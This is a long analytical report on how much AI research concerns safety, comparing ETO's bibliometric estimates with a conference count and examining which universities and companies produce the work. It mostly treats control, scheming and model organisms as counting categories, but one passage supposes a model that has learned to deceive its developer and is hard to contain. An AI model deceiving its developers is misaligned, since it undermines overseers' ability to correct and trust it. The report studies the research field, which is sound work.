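On 16 October 2025, ETO recorded a major change in how it identifies affiliations in its corpus. Until then it had mostly relied on affiliations cleaned by its suppliers. It now uses its own software to match the raw text of each affiliation to an organisation. ETO reports that this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organisation affiliations, and that the results were better than the old data.

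ETO also corrected wrong affiliations, which lowered some publication counts. The 3.5 million additions come to about one for every 80 articles in a corpus of more than 280 million. ETO's figures cover all of scholarship, so they don't show how much coverage of safety research improved, or for which countries.

The same revision also removed Web of Science. ETO's check is useful evidence that this didn't skew its broad totals, but a subject as small as AI safety could have lost more or less than the 7% lost overall. ETO may also have lost some affiliations for papers it still holds through other sources.

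ETO says the latest *Almanac* uses the revised data. ETO's first analysis came before the revision, so changes in the data may partly explain why the American share of safety articles fell from 40% in that analysis to 21% in the current tables. The revision's net effect on the American figure is unclear, because added affiliations would normally raise a country's share, while corrections could lower it.

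### How the conference count finds organisations

The conference count is based on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, not on an attempt to identify every author's employer. A program searched for these names in the front matter and acknowledgments of each safety paper. A language model then checked every match, labelled it as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a mere mention, and chose a primary organisation. The check is necessary because a paper that tests one of Anthropic's models, for example, will probably name the company whether or not anyone there worked on it.

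The search covers affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments, so it can miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of organisational affiliations. Even if every missed affiliation belonged to a different paper with no other match, the number of papers with a known connection would rise only from roughly 600 to about 670, out of some 2,300. Leaving an organisation off the list could matter more, because it then gets no credit, however many papers it publishes.

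The test for leading a paper was also stricter for companies. A company counts as the primary organisation only if its own authors led the work, which is a large part of why Google DeepMind has 42 papers by primary attribution and 107 by any affiliation. The researchers say in a footnote that they deliberately made the classifier more lenient towards other organisations, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored. If the fifth author of the invented paper worked at Mila instead of Tsinghua, Mila might receive all the credit for a project that Berkeley led, while DeepMind, also with one author, would receive none.

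## Safety's share of all AI research

ETO has twice estimated that safety makes up about 2% of AI research, and its current tables imply about 3%. The 2026 conference count uses a much narrower definition but gives 8.3% for its latest year. The figures differ mainly because they cover different years, and safety's share has risen quickly.

### ETO's estimates

Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in two analyses by ETO. In the first, published in 2024, ETO found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. *Still a drop in the bucket*, published a year later, reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles published each year roughly quadrupled over each period, growing 315% in the first and 312% in the second.

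The two periods share five years. If ETO's data for those years had stayed the same, 2023 alone would account for at least 15,000 safety articles, a third of the six-year total. ETO reported an especially big jump in 2023, but it may also have added more articles from earlier years to its data.

Safety made up about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024, based on figures ETO gave when it announced the *Almanac*'s current data. ETO didn't state this share itself. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world total, so the total is roughly 56,000. It could be from about 55,000 to 58,000 because ETO rounds its percentages. Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles of all kinds, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide.

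| Published | Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated from ETO's tables) | about 3% (calculated from ETO's tables) |

The two estimates are not comparable enough to show that the share rose by half in a year. If 45,000 articles were 2% of AI research, there were 2.25 million AI articles in 2018–2023. The current data imply only 1.84 million for 2019–2024, although AI research was growing. Rounding could explain much of the gap, since a true share of 2.4% would imply under 1.9 million. Changes to the corpus, such as the loss of Web of Science, may explain the rest. If those changes removed a larger proportion of all AI articles than of safety articles, they raised safety's share even if the research itself did not change.

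### Why a pooled share lags

Each of ETO's shares pools six years. If *a*(*t*) is the number of AI articles in year *t* and *s*(*t*) is safety's share of them, the pooled share is

Σ *a*(*t*)*s*(*t*) / Σ *a*(*t*).

The pooled share is an average of the yearly shares, weighted by the number of AI articles in each year. When safety research grows faster than AI research as a whole, the yearly share rises and the pooled share lags behind it.

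Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries that appear in ETO's main tables for both. In the United States, safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and AI articles by 35%, so safety's yearly share of AI articles rose by 23% (1.66/1.35 = 1.23). In China, safety articles grew by 365% and AI articles by 119%, so safety's share more than doubled.

The level in each year depends on how the growth was spread over the period. If both safety and AI research had grown at a steady rate, the yearly shares would be roughly these:

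| Country | Pooled share, 2019–2024 | Estimated share in 2019 | Estimated share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| China | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The worldwide share probably rose too, but by less than one might expect from these national figures. China and India produce a growing part of the world's AI research, and safety makes up less of that research there than in the United States.

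The yearly world totals for AI in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) draw on the same underlying data as ETO's safety total, but they aren't a suitable denominator for it. They are sums of country totals, so they include an article with American and Chinese authors twice and omit articles with no known country. Our World in Data also warns that counts for recent years are incomplete.

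Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, says that the number of AI publications continued to grow in 2025. Safety research has to grow at least as fast to keep its share of the total.

### The conference count year by year

The conference count gives a separate figure for each year, so it shows the trend directly.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
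|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The pooled share of 4.2% is about half the share in 2026 and 13 times the share in 2019, so it is a poor estimate for either year.

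The number of safety papers accepted by the conferences grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, while the number of all accepted papers grew 4.4-fold, so safety's share rose 25-fold. That last figure depends heavily on the 2019 count of only nine safety papers, and three more would have cut it to 19-fold. The rise since 2023 is more reliable. The share is now more than five times as high as it was then, and the largest single increase came in 2024.

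The count doesn't yet include NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 24 September as the date for notifying authors of decisions, and NeurIPS (2026) will hold the conference in December. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, which was 43% of all the papers counted for that year. If NeurIPS accepts the same number in 2026 and 6.1% of them are on safety, as in the 2025 row, the full-year share will be about 7.7%. If 10% are on safety, it will be about 8.8%. Both shares are higher than in 2025.

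Some of the growth may come from how the count defines safety. Its safety class covers frontier AI and misalignment, and in 2019 few people had access to anything like today's frontier models. A researcher who used to attack image classifiers and now attacks chatbots may have moved into the class while doing much the same work. ETO found that researchers published more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%, so many researchers have probably made a similar switch. The newer papers would be no less relevant to safety, but the number of people working on such problems would have grown more slowly than the number of papers in the class.

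### Why the narrower count gives a larger share

The 8.3% figure is higher than ETO's 3% mostly because the two cover different years. The 8.3% is for 2026 alone, which ETO's data don't reach. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were on safety. That is lower than ETO's share for the same years, as expected given ETO's broader definition.

The two totals also contain different kinds of research. ETO's 1.84 million articles include many that apply AI to other fields. Nearly 200,000, or roughly 10%, concern medicine. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, contributed to 1,834 of the total, more than Meta did. An article on reading X-rays or forecasting demand for power is unlikely to be about safety, even under ETO's definition. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish more work on machine learning itself, so a larger share of their papers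 could be about safety.

The papers the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2024 also equal less than 2% of ETO's AI total for those years, so a large change at the conferences could leave ETO's rounded percentages unchanged. ETO's figure is better for estimating how much of the world's AI research deals with safety in a broad sense, while the conference figure is better for judging how far frontier safety has entered mainstream machine learning.

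### What the growth consists of

The conference researchers' totals by subject combine all eight years, but they mostly reflect recent work because 2,113 of the 2,328 safety papers (91%) date from 2024 or later.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
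| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to judge) | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, scheming and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing but is still a small part of the total.

Several subjects that get a lot of attention in discussions of catastrophic risk barely appear in the count. It includes nine papers on control, five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it), three on biological risk and two on the welfare of AI systems. Even if all nine control papers date from 2024 or later, they make up fewer than three in every 10,000 of the 33,133 papers that the conferences accepted in that time.

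These small numbers may be undercounts. A study of how to watch an untrustworthy model for sabotage might be counted under monitoring, which has 53 papers, and the count excludes any control work that researchers release only as preprints or reports.

Theory has also become a small part of the field. The conference count includes 27 papers on agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and eight on strategy and forecasting. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

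So the growth is mainly in work on understanding models, training them to behave well and making them harder to misuse. Most of it also comes from researchers with no known link to a dedicated safety organisation.

### From a small share to neglect

When ETO released its first estimate, Semafor reported that the estimate raised questions about public and private priorities. A share of 2% or 3% means that the field is neglected only if the right share is much larger, papers are a fair measure of effort, and the rest of AI research contributes little to safety.

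Semafor pointed out that CSET, ETO's parent body, has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a major advocate of AI safety. This funding isn't a strong reason to distrust the estimate, because ETO chose a broad definition of safety research, and a narrow one would have made the field look more neglected.

#### What would the right share be?

Nobody has a good way to calculate safety's share of all AI research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post that classifies three companies' publications, says companies should devote a "very high" share of their research to safety, but defers the argument for this.

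Semafor also described the opposite view, held by effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They think the risks are overblown and that 30,000 safety papers is a lot for such a young technology. Semafor asked how many papers people had written on car safety before the Model T. The comparison is weak because engineers had decades to learn from crashes, while people who worry about advanced AI think some failures may not leave a chance to learn. Still, 30,000 papers is a large amount of work, even if it is a low percentage of all AI research.

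Others think no amount of safety research would be enough, which would mean that raising its share would achieve little. Semafor quoted Tamlyn Hunt, who argued in *Scientific American* that people could never reliably control a superintelligent system. Semafor took this as a case for pausing development.

Safety's share of AI research is a poor measure of how much more safety research is needed. If hospitals published another 100,000 articles on medical AI, safety's share would fall even though no safety problem had become harder. Funders need to know how much good an additional safety paper would do, which depends on which problems remain unsolved and who could work on them. It is therefore better to judge neglect subject by subject. If a powerful model might work against its developer, nine conference papers on containing it seem very few, even allowing for work published elsewhere. Interpretability,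 with 657 papers, is harder to call neglected.

#### Do papers measure effort?

ETO calls published research a "single, incomplete indicator" of activity in a field. A short theoretical note and a year of experiments by 30 people each count as one article. Companies also do safety work they don't publish, and Semafor expected them to say that safety is built into their products.

This reply is reasonable, but counting unpublished work wouldn't necessarily raise safety's share. Companies also keep capability research secret, and they have stronger commercial reasons to do so. Semafor noted that large technology companies had published fewer papers since ChatGPT's release and kept most of their breakthroughs to themselves. If they hold back a larger fraction of their capability research than of their safety research, the published share overstates safety's share of their work.

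Safety's share of a company's publications can also change when its share of the company's effort doesn't. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen, but its author suggests that staff working on capabilities may have started to publish more.

The number of safety papers at conferences also depends on what reviewers choose to accept. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of the papers submitted to its main track in 2025. If reviewers have become more willing to accept safety papers, safety's share of accepted papers would have risen faster than its share of submissions. The conference count covers only accepted papers, so it can't distinguish a change in reviewers' preferences from a change in submissions.

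#### Does other research also improve safety?

Work on making models more accurate or better at following instructions can prevent accidents. Semafor also mentioned the argument that researchers have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect people from it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of a safety idea that became ordinary practice in AI research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says that it "won and dissolved into mainstream ML". Papers that improve such methods may no longer mention safety, so a count of safety papers may miss some work that descends from safety research. If so, safety's small share of AI research partly reflects the field's success.

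The overlap between safety and capability research can also inflate safety's share. Alignment training is the second-largest subject in the conference count, and making a model follow its developer's wishes more closely usually makes it a better product. Companies would have paid for some of those 457 papers even if they had no concern about safety. Anyone who counts capability research as partly safety work should also count some safety research as partly capability work, and it isn't clear which adjustment would be larger.

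This overlap helps less with the subjects that have the fewest papers. If a model has learned to deceive its developer, making it more accurate doesn't make it easier to contain and may make it harder. General progress in AI therefore addresses worries about everyday errors better than worries about scheming.

#### Do citations make up for it?

ETO found that AI safety articles are cited more often, on average, than AI articles overall. In its first analysis, the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the second, the figures were 28 and 16. These figures may understate the difference, because safety research is growing faster, so its articles tend to be newer and have had less time to collect citations.

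Safety's share of AI research is also small when measured by citations. Safety accounts for 2% of AI articles, and its articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. It would therefore receive 3.5% of all citations to AI research (2% × 28/16).

Part of the lead also comes from where the authors work. American articles have more citations than average, and they make up 21% of safety research but only 14% of AI research. The lead is usually smaller within a single country. In the current tables, American safety articles average 48.1 citations and American AI articles 33.9, a lead of 42%. The lead is 59% in China but only 11% in Britain, where the averages are 37.8 and 34.2. Of the nine countries in both tables, only Japan has a lead above the 75% ETO found worldwide in its second analysis.

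Average citation counts are also a poor guide to how often a typical article is cited. The 1,643 American safety articles among the top-cited average 235.3 citations each, while the other 10,186 average about 18. The top-cited articles are 14% of American safety articles but received about 68% of the citations.

High citation counts are weak evidence that safety research isn't neglected. They show that other researchers find the work useful, or at least worth mentioning, but a field can be widely read and still have too few researchers. Heavy use of a small body of research could even be a reason to fund more of it. ETO's averages also cover a broad category, so popular work on explainability or robustness could account for the lead even if hardly anyone cites research on control.

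## Universities and the concentration of output

Seven of the ten organisations in ETO's current ranking by number of safety articles are universities. Carnegie Mellon is first with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, but that is little more than 1% of the roughly 56,000 published worldwide. The largest producers have a much bigger share of the most-cited articles.

### ETO's two rankings

ETO last updated the *Almanac*'s site in August 2026. The table combines ETO's rankings of organisations by number of safety articles and by number of top-cited safety articles, both of which use ETO's full counting. The last column gives the share of each organisation's safety articles that are top-cited.

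| Organisation | Safety articles | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Proportion top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 | 17% |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 21% |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 21% |
| Google (inferred) | 363 | 199.5 | 119 | 33% |
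| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 | outside top ten | |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | outside top ten | |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 26% |
| Nanyang Technological University | outside top ten | | 75 | |
| University of Washington | outside top ten | | 73 | |

Identifying the American organisation with 363 articles as Google is an inference. The organisation also tops ETO's list of companies, which has separate entries for Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Google topped one ranking or the other in both earlier editions.

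About 10% of all safety articles are top-cited by definition, and all eight organisations that appear in both rankings exceed that rate. A small share of these organisations' articles received most of their citations. Carnegie Mellon's 126 top-cited articles received about 79% of the citations to its safety research, and its other 520 articles average about 24 citations each.

Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles, but they average 162.9 citations, the lowest figure in the top-cited ranking. Carnegie Mellon's articles average 365.7. The age of the articles probably explains part of the difference. A recent article can be top-cited for its year with far fewer citations than an older one, and Chinese safety research has grown much faster than American research.

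The order has changed a lot between editions. For 2018–2023, ETO ranked Google first by volume, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with Tsinghua fifth. Google is now seventh and Tsinghua second. The leader of the top-cited ranking has changed with each edition, from Google to Carnegie Mellon to Tsinghua.

The last two editions share five of their six years, so new research alone is unlikely to have changed Google's rank so much. ETO may have moved some of Google's articles to separate entries for parts of the company when it revised its affiliation data. The exact order therefore deserves little weight, especially where the gaps are small, as with MIT's seven-article lead over Stanford.

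### The concentration ratio

A concentration ratio is the share of all papers that comes from the largest producers. If *x*₁ is the output of the largest organisation, *x*₂ that of the second largest and so on, and *T* is the total number of papers, the ratio for the top ten is

*CR*₁₀ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀) / *T*.

The ten largest producers have 4,424 credits, equal to 7.9% of the 56,000 safety articles. The ten organisations in the top-cited ranking have 973 credits, equal to 17.7% of the roughly 5,500 top-cited articles. That total is estimated from ETO's figures, which show that American organisations contributed to 1,643 top-cited articles, or 30% of them. Each top ten includes seven universities, whose credits alone equal 5.8% of all safety articles in the first ranking and 12.5% of top-cited articles in the second.

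Full counting makes these ratios too high because it counts a joint paper once for each organisation. If 600 of the articles had authors at exactly two of the ten organisations, the ten would have contributed to 3,824 different articles, or 6.8%. Fractional counting would lower the ratio further, because the ten would also share credit with outside co-authors.

Missing affiliations have the opposite effect. Suppose 21% of safety articles have no author data, as in ETO's corpus as a whole, and the leading organisations are as common among those articles as among the rest. The ratios would then rise to about 10% for all articles and 22% for top-cited ones. The correction for top-cited articles may be too large, since well-known articles probably have better records than obscure ones.

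### Do a few universities dominate?

In ETO's data, it takes at least 83 organisations to account for half of all safety articles, which doesn't support the idea that a few elite universities dominate the broad literature. The tenth-ranked organisation has 326 articles, and this minimum assumes that every organisation below it has just as many and that none of them wrote a paper together. The real number must be much higher, because output falls further down the ranking.

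The idea has more support for top-cited articles. By the same calculation, at least 35 organisations are needed to account for half of them, and the top ten's share is more than twice as high as for all articles. Still, more than four-fifths of top-cited articles have no recorded author at any of the ten.

An 18% share could still bring a lot of influence if other researchers build on those articles. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI bias research in *Whose fairness?*. They studied 692 papers and found that the American lead was largest in general work on fairness, which supplies definitions and benchmarks to more applied areas such as health. They worry that methods developed in a few places may not work for people elsewhere. Leading safety groups could have similar influence, but ETO's counts don't show whose methods other researchers adopted.

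### Narrower definitions

A few institutions could still dominate a more narrowly defined field. In the 2026 conference count, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 232 credits for about 2,300 safety papers. That is about 10%, a larger share than ten organisations combined have in ETO's broad literature.

This is decent evidence that frontier safety research is more concentrated, but it concerns companies and only three selective conferences. The researchers searched for safety organisations from a list, so they can't rank ordinary universities. Their data also show the field spreading beyond that list. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text (16%) in 2026.

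The corpora of Strauss and colleagues and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh can't settle the matter, because both depend on institutions chosen in advance.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how concentrated bias research is among institutions, though this research counts as AI safety only under a broad definition. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every institution has the same output and close to 1 when a single institution has all of it. The coefficient was 0.59 across the 703 institutions with any author on a paper, and 0.39 across the 369 institutions with a first author. They conclude that more institutions share in leading the research than the participation figures suggest.

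That conclusion depends on leaving out the 334 institutions that took part but never had a first author. If *G* is the Gini coefficient for *n* institutions, adding institutions with no output until there are *N* changes it to

*G*′ = 1 − (*n*/*N*)(1 − *G*).

With *n* = 369, *N* = 703 and *G* = 0.3867, the result is 0.68. Among all institutions in the field, leadership is therefore more concentrated than participation.

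Universities seem to lead more often than companies when the two work together. Among the leading institutions in general fairness research, Google had the largest share of contributions by all authors, at 18.6%, but only 9.6% of those by first authors. Carnegie Mellon's share was 11.1% for all authors and 15.8% for first authors.

### Who writes with whom

Output can also be concentrated among individual researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. These had 20,690 authors, 78% of whom appeared on only one of the selected papers. Most contributors were therefore new to the field or published in it only occasionally, at least at these conferences.

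Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, linking people who had written a paper together. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains.

Most of that concentration has little to do with the boundary between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random and left the network as it was, the figure was still 52.9%. When they instead rewired the links at random but kept each person's number of co-authors the same, it fell to 38.3%. A few people evidently connect many others, whatever their subject. Roytburg and Miller don't rank institutions, so these people could work at a handful of universities or at dozens.

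### Comparison with foundation-model research

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on these models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They credited each paper to the first institution its senior author listed.

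| Type | Institutions | Papers | Share of papers | Mean per institution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 611 | 4,851 | 74% | 7.93 | 16.62 |
| Industrial | 163 | 1,425 | 22% | 8.72 | 29.05 |

Another 239 papers came from hospitals, independent researchers and others. The total of 6,515 is higher than the 5,889 accepted papers that Hao and colleagues report, apparently because it includes papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR.

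The average university and the average company published about the same number of papers, but the standard deviations show that output was uneven in both groups. They can be turned into an effective number of institutions, meaning how many equally productive institutions would give the same degree of concentration. For *n* institutions with mean output *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, this is

*n* / (1 + *σ*²/*μ*²).

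The result is about 113 for the 611 academic institutions and 13 for the 163 companies. Universities produced most of the research, and their output was spread much more evenly among them than companies' output was. Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university, followed by Tsinghua, Meta and Stanford.

Companies rank lower in ETO's safety data, where six organisations come before Google. The choice of papers is a more likely reason than the counting rule. ETO's broad definition covers a good deal of safety research outside the main AI conferences, while its full counting should help companies if they often contribute to papers that others lead, as Google does in bias research. A fair comparison would need safety papers from the same eight conferences, with credit going to the senior author's institution.

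### What could produce concentration

The size of AI departments probably explains much of the ranking, since a large department will produce many safety papers even if it has no special interest in the subject. In Strauss and colleagues' fractional count of all generative AI papers from the six universities they studied, Carnegie Mellon has 878, Stanford 828 and MIT 607. The same three lead the American universities in ETO's safety ranking.

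Differences in computing resources could matter too, but the evidence comes from AI research in general. Hao and colleagues found that institutions using more computing power, measured in operations per second, tended to publish more and receive more citations. The link with output was clearest among companies. The number of GPUs, the processors that run most AI experiments, correlated only modestly with citations. Rich institutions also have more staff and better reputations, so it is hard to say how much computing power itself contributes.

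Accepted papers typically used just four GPUs, although only about one in six reported a number. Papers on security, including adversarial robustness, used somewhat less computing power than others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A lack of computing power may seriously hinder safety researchers who want to train large models but hardly affect those working on theory.

Strauss and colleagues discuss access to models as a problem for safety research specifically. Companies hold the logs of how people use their systems, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Academic partners usually get limited access and may need the company's approval to publish. These limits could plausibly reduce how much universities publish, but Strauss and colleagues don't measure that effect. Limited access also does more to explain companies' advantage over universities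 than one university's advantage over another.

Special partnerships with companies probably account for little of the leading universities' output, though they could give some universities an edge. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the companies and universities in their data. Models with openly available weights also make access less of a problem. Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and examine, were the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied.

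In the conference count, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy for funding, and 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder. Most philanthropic support for this research evidently comes from one source, though it could still go to many universities. Government money may matter more than philanthropic money for universities in general. Of the foundation-model papers that named a type of funder, about 85% named a government, 29% a company and 10% a foundation.

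Supervisors may concentrate research by attracting students and grants to one place, then spread it when their students start groups elsewhere. The well-connected authors in Roytburg and Miller's network fit this account, but Roytburg and Miller don't say which of these authors supervise students, so the effect on safety research remains an inference.

Some universities that produce many safety articles are cited more than their national average. Carnegie Mellon's safety articles average 90.3 citations and Berkeley's 84.4, compared with 48.1 for all American safety articles. The Technical University of Munich, also a large producer, averages 27.5, below the German average of 32.3.

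These differences could reflect better research, popular subjects or famous authors. Shrestha and colleagues point to the "Matthew effect", in which recognition goes to people who already have it. The bias papers they studied had a mean of 93.5 citations and a median of nine, which is consistent with that effect but could also mean that a few papers were much more useful than the rest. Company co-authors may also increase citations. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Färber and colleagues that AI papers involving companies received significantly more citations than purely academic ones.

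Citations could only indirectly explain why some universities publish more articles, if a well-cited group attracts students and money more easily and then writes more papers.

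## What companies publish

Companies write a small part of the safety literature, but their papers attract more citations than most. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data have 1,787 credits for 2019 to 2024, equal to about 3% of the world total. Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together have almost as many (1,728). The companies' articles average about 97 citations, twice the average for American safety articles.

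### ETO's ranking of companies

| Company | Country | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (inferred) | United States | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | United States | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | Germany | 93 | 59.6 |
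| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 63.1 |

The three Chinese companies together have published 363 articles, the same number as Google. Every company except IBM averages more citations per article than its country does for safety research as a whole. A minority of papers receives most of these citations. Google's 119 top-cited articles received about 89% of the citations to its safety research, and its other 244 articles average 33 citations each.

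Several of these companies rarely come up in discussions of catastrophic risk. IBM ranks third and Bosch, an engineering company, ranks eighth. ETO's broad definition probably raises their rankings because it covers robustness and explainability, which matter to companies that sell software to banks or put it in cars.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are missing

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the table, partly because they publish few papers. A company needed 76 safety articles to make the top ten. Strauss and colleagues, who divide credit for each paper among its authors, found only 64 generative AI papers of any kind from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025. Counting each paper in full would give higher numbers, but only some of those papers are on safety.

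The two counts also cover different periods. OpenAI is on 74 safety papers in the 2026 conference count and Anthropic is on 51, but three-quarters of all the safety papers in that count date from 2025 or 2026, after ETO's period ends. If the same share holds for each company, about 19 of OpenAI's papers and 13 of Anthropic's fall within ETO's period.

Databases also miss some of the companies' work. OpenAlex lacks Anthropic's papers and other research that companies publish only on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues added papers from those websites, but their data still lacked the final version of one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions. It had about 13,000 citations, equal to nearly three-quarters of the 17,709 they recorded for all of OpenAI's work.

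Google DeepMind's position in ETO's ranking is also uncertain, because ETO may list some of its papers separately from Google's 363.

### Joining papers and leading them

In the conference count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers but leads only 42. No company leads more, so OpenAI led at most 42 of its 74 papers. Company researchers evidently spend much of their time on projects that other people lead. The researchers who did the count attribute this to co-authorship and mentoring, for example through fellowship programmes that place newcomers with company staff.

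These figures may understate how much mentoring company employees do. A paper counts toward a company's total only if one of the company's employees is an author, so mentors who appear only in the acknowledgments don't count.

The figure of 107 also doesn't measure how much research DeepMind's staff directed, because a mentor may choose the question and supply the method, or only comment on a draft.

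Studies of AI research in general suggest, by contrast, that companies and universities seldom work together. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found much less collaboration between universities and companies than random mixing of authors would produce.

Random mixing is a demanding standard, though. If a share *q* of all authors work at companies and a paper's *n* authors are drawn at random, the chance that the paper includes both kinds of author is

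1 − *q*ⁿ − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 20% and five authors per paper, two-thirds of papers would be joint. Nearly any field would fall short of that, because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution. Collaboration could well be low by this standard even if company staff appear on many papers that others lead.

### What three laboratories studied, 2022 to 2024

The IAPS review by Delaney and colleagues is two years old, but it remains the most careful account of which safety problems the leading companies chose to publish on. They read through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and used a program to search arXiv for preprints with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They put each paper in the single category that fitted best and used a language model to check their choices.

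Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 papers in eight approaches, and a summary on the IAPS website gives those figures. They later found that faulty code had excluded relevant preprints. Their corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, has 80 papers in nine approaches. The correction didn't change which three approaches they expected companies to keep neglecting.

| Approach | Papers | Expected change in companies' research |
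|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Remains well covered |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Remains well covered |
| Robustness | 10 | Remains well covered |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Remains well covered |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little increase |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little increase |
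| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little increase |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Some increase |

The two most common approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers, and the four most common for 69. Companies may also have published work on the approaches with a count of zero. DeepMind, for example, had published on cooperation among AI systems, including a set of tests called Melting Pot, but the search missed this work because the titles lacked the right keywords, the first author worked elsewhere or DeepMind's website didn't link to it.

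The review's text compares the companies only on interpretability, where it attributes 12 of 17 papers to Anthropic. The corrected version has 19 papers in that category, so the comparison probably predates the correction. In a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a LessWrong post about the review, Arthur Conmy wrote that the review's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. The other two companies have five papers combined in the older figures. Doubling that to ten would still leave Anthropic ahead, but only by two papers.

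#### What companies have reason to study

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from researching each approach. They considered its reputation, present and future regulation, and whether the research would make its products more useful. They deliberately left out the values of staff and founders, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risk. It is hard to predict which topics those values would favour, and they may have less influence as more money comes to depend on AI.

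Training chatbots with human feedback does well on all three counts. It makes them less likely to insult people or give illegal advice, and much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques that already work over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person decides who is right.

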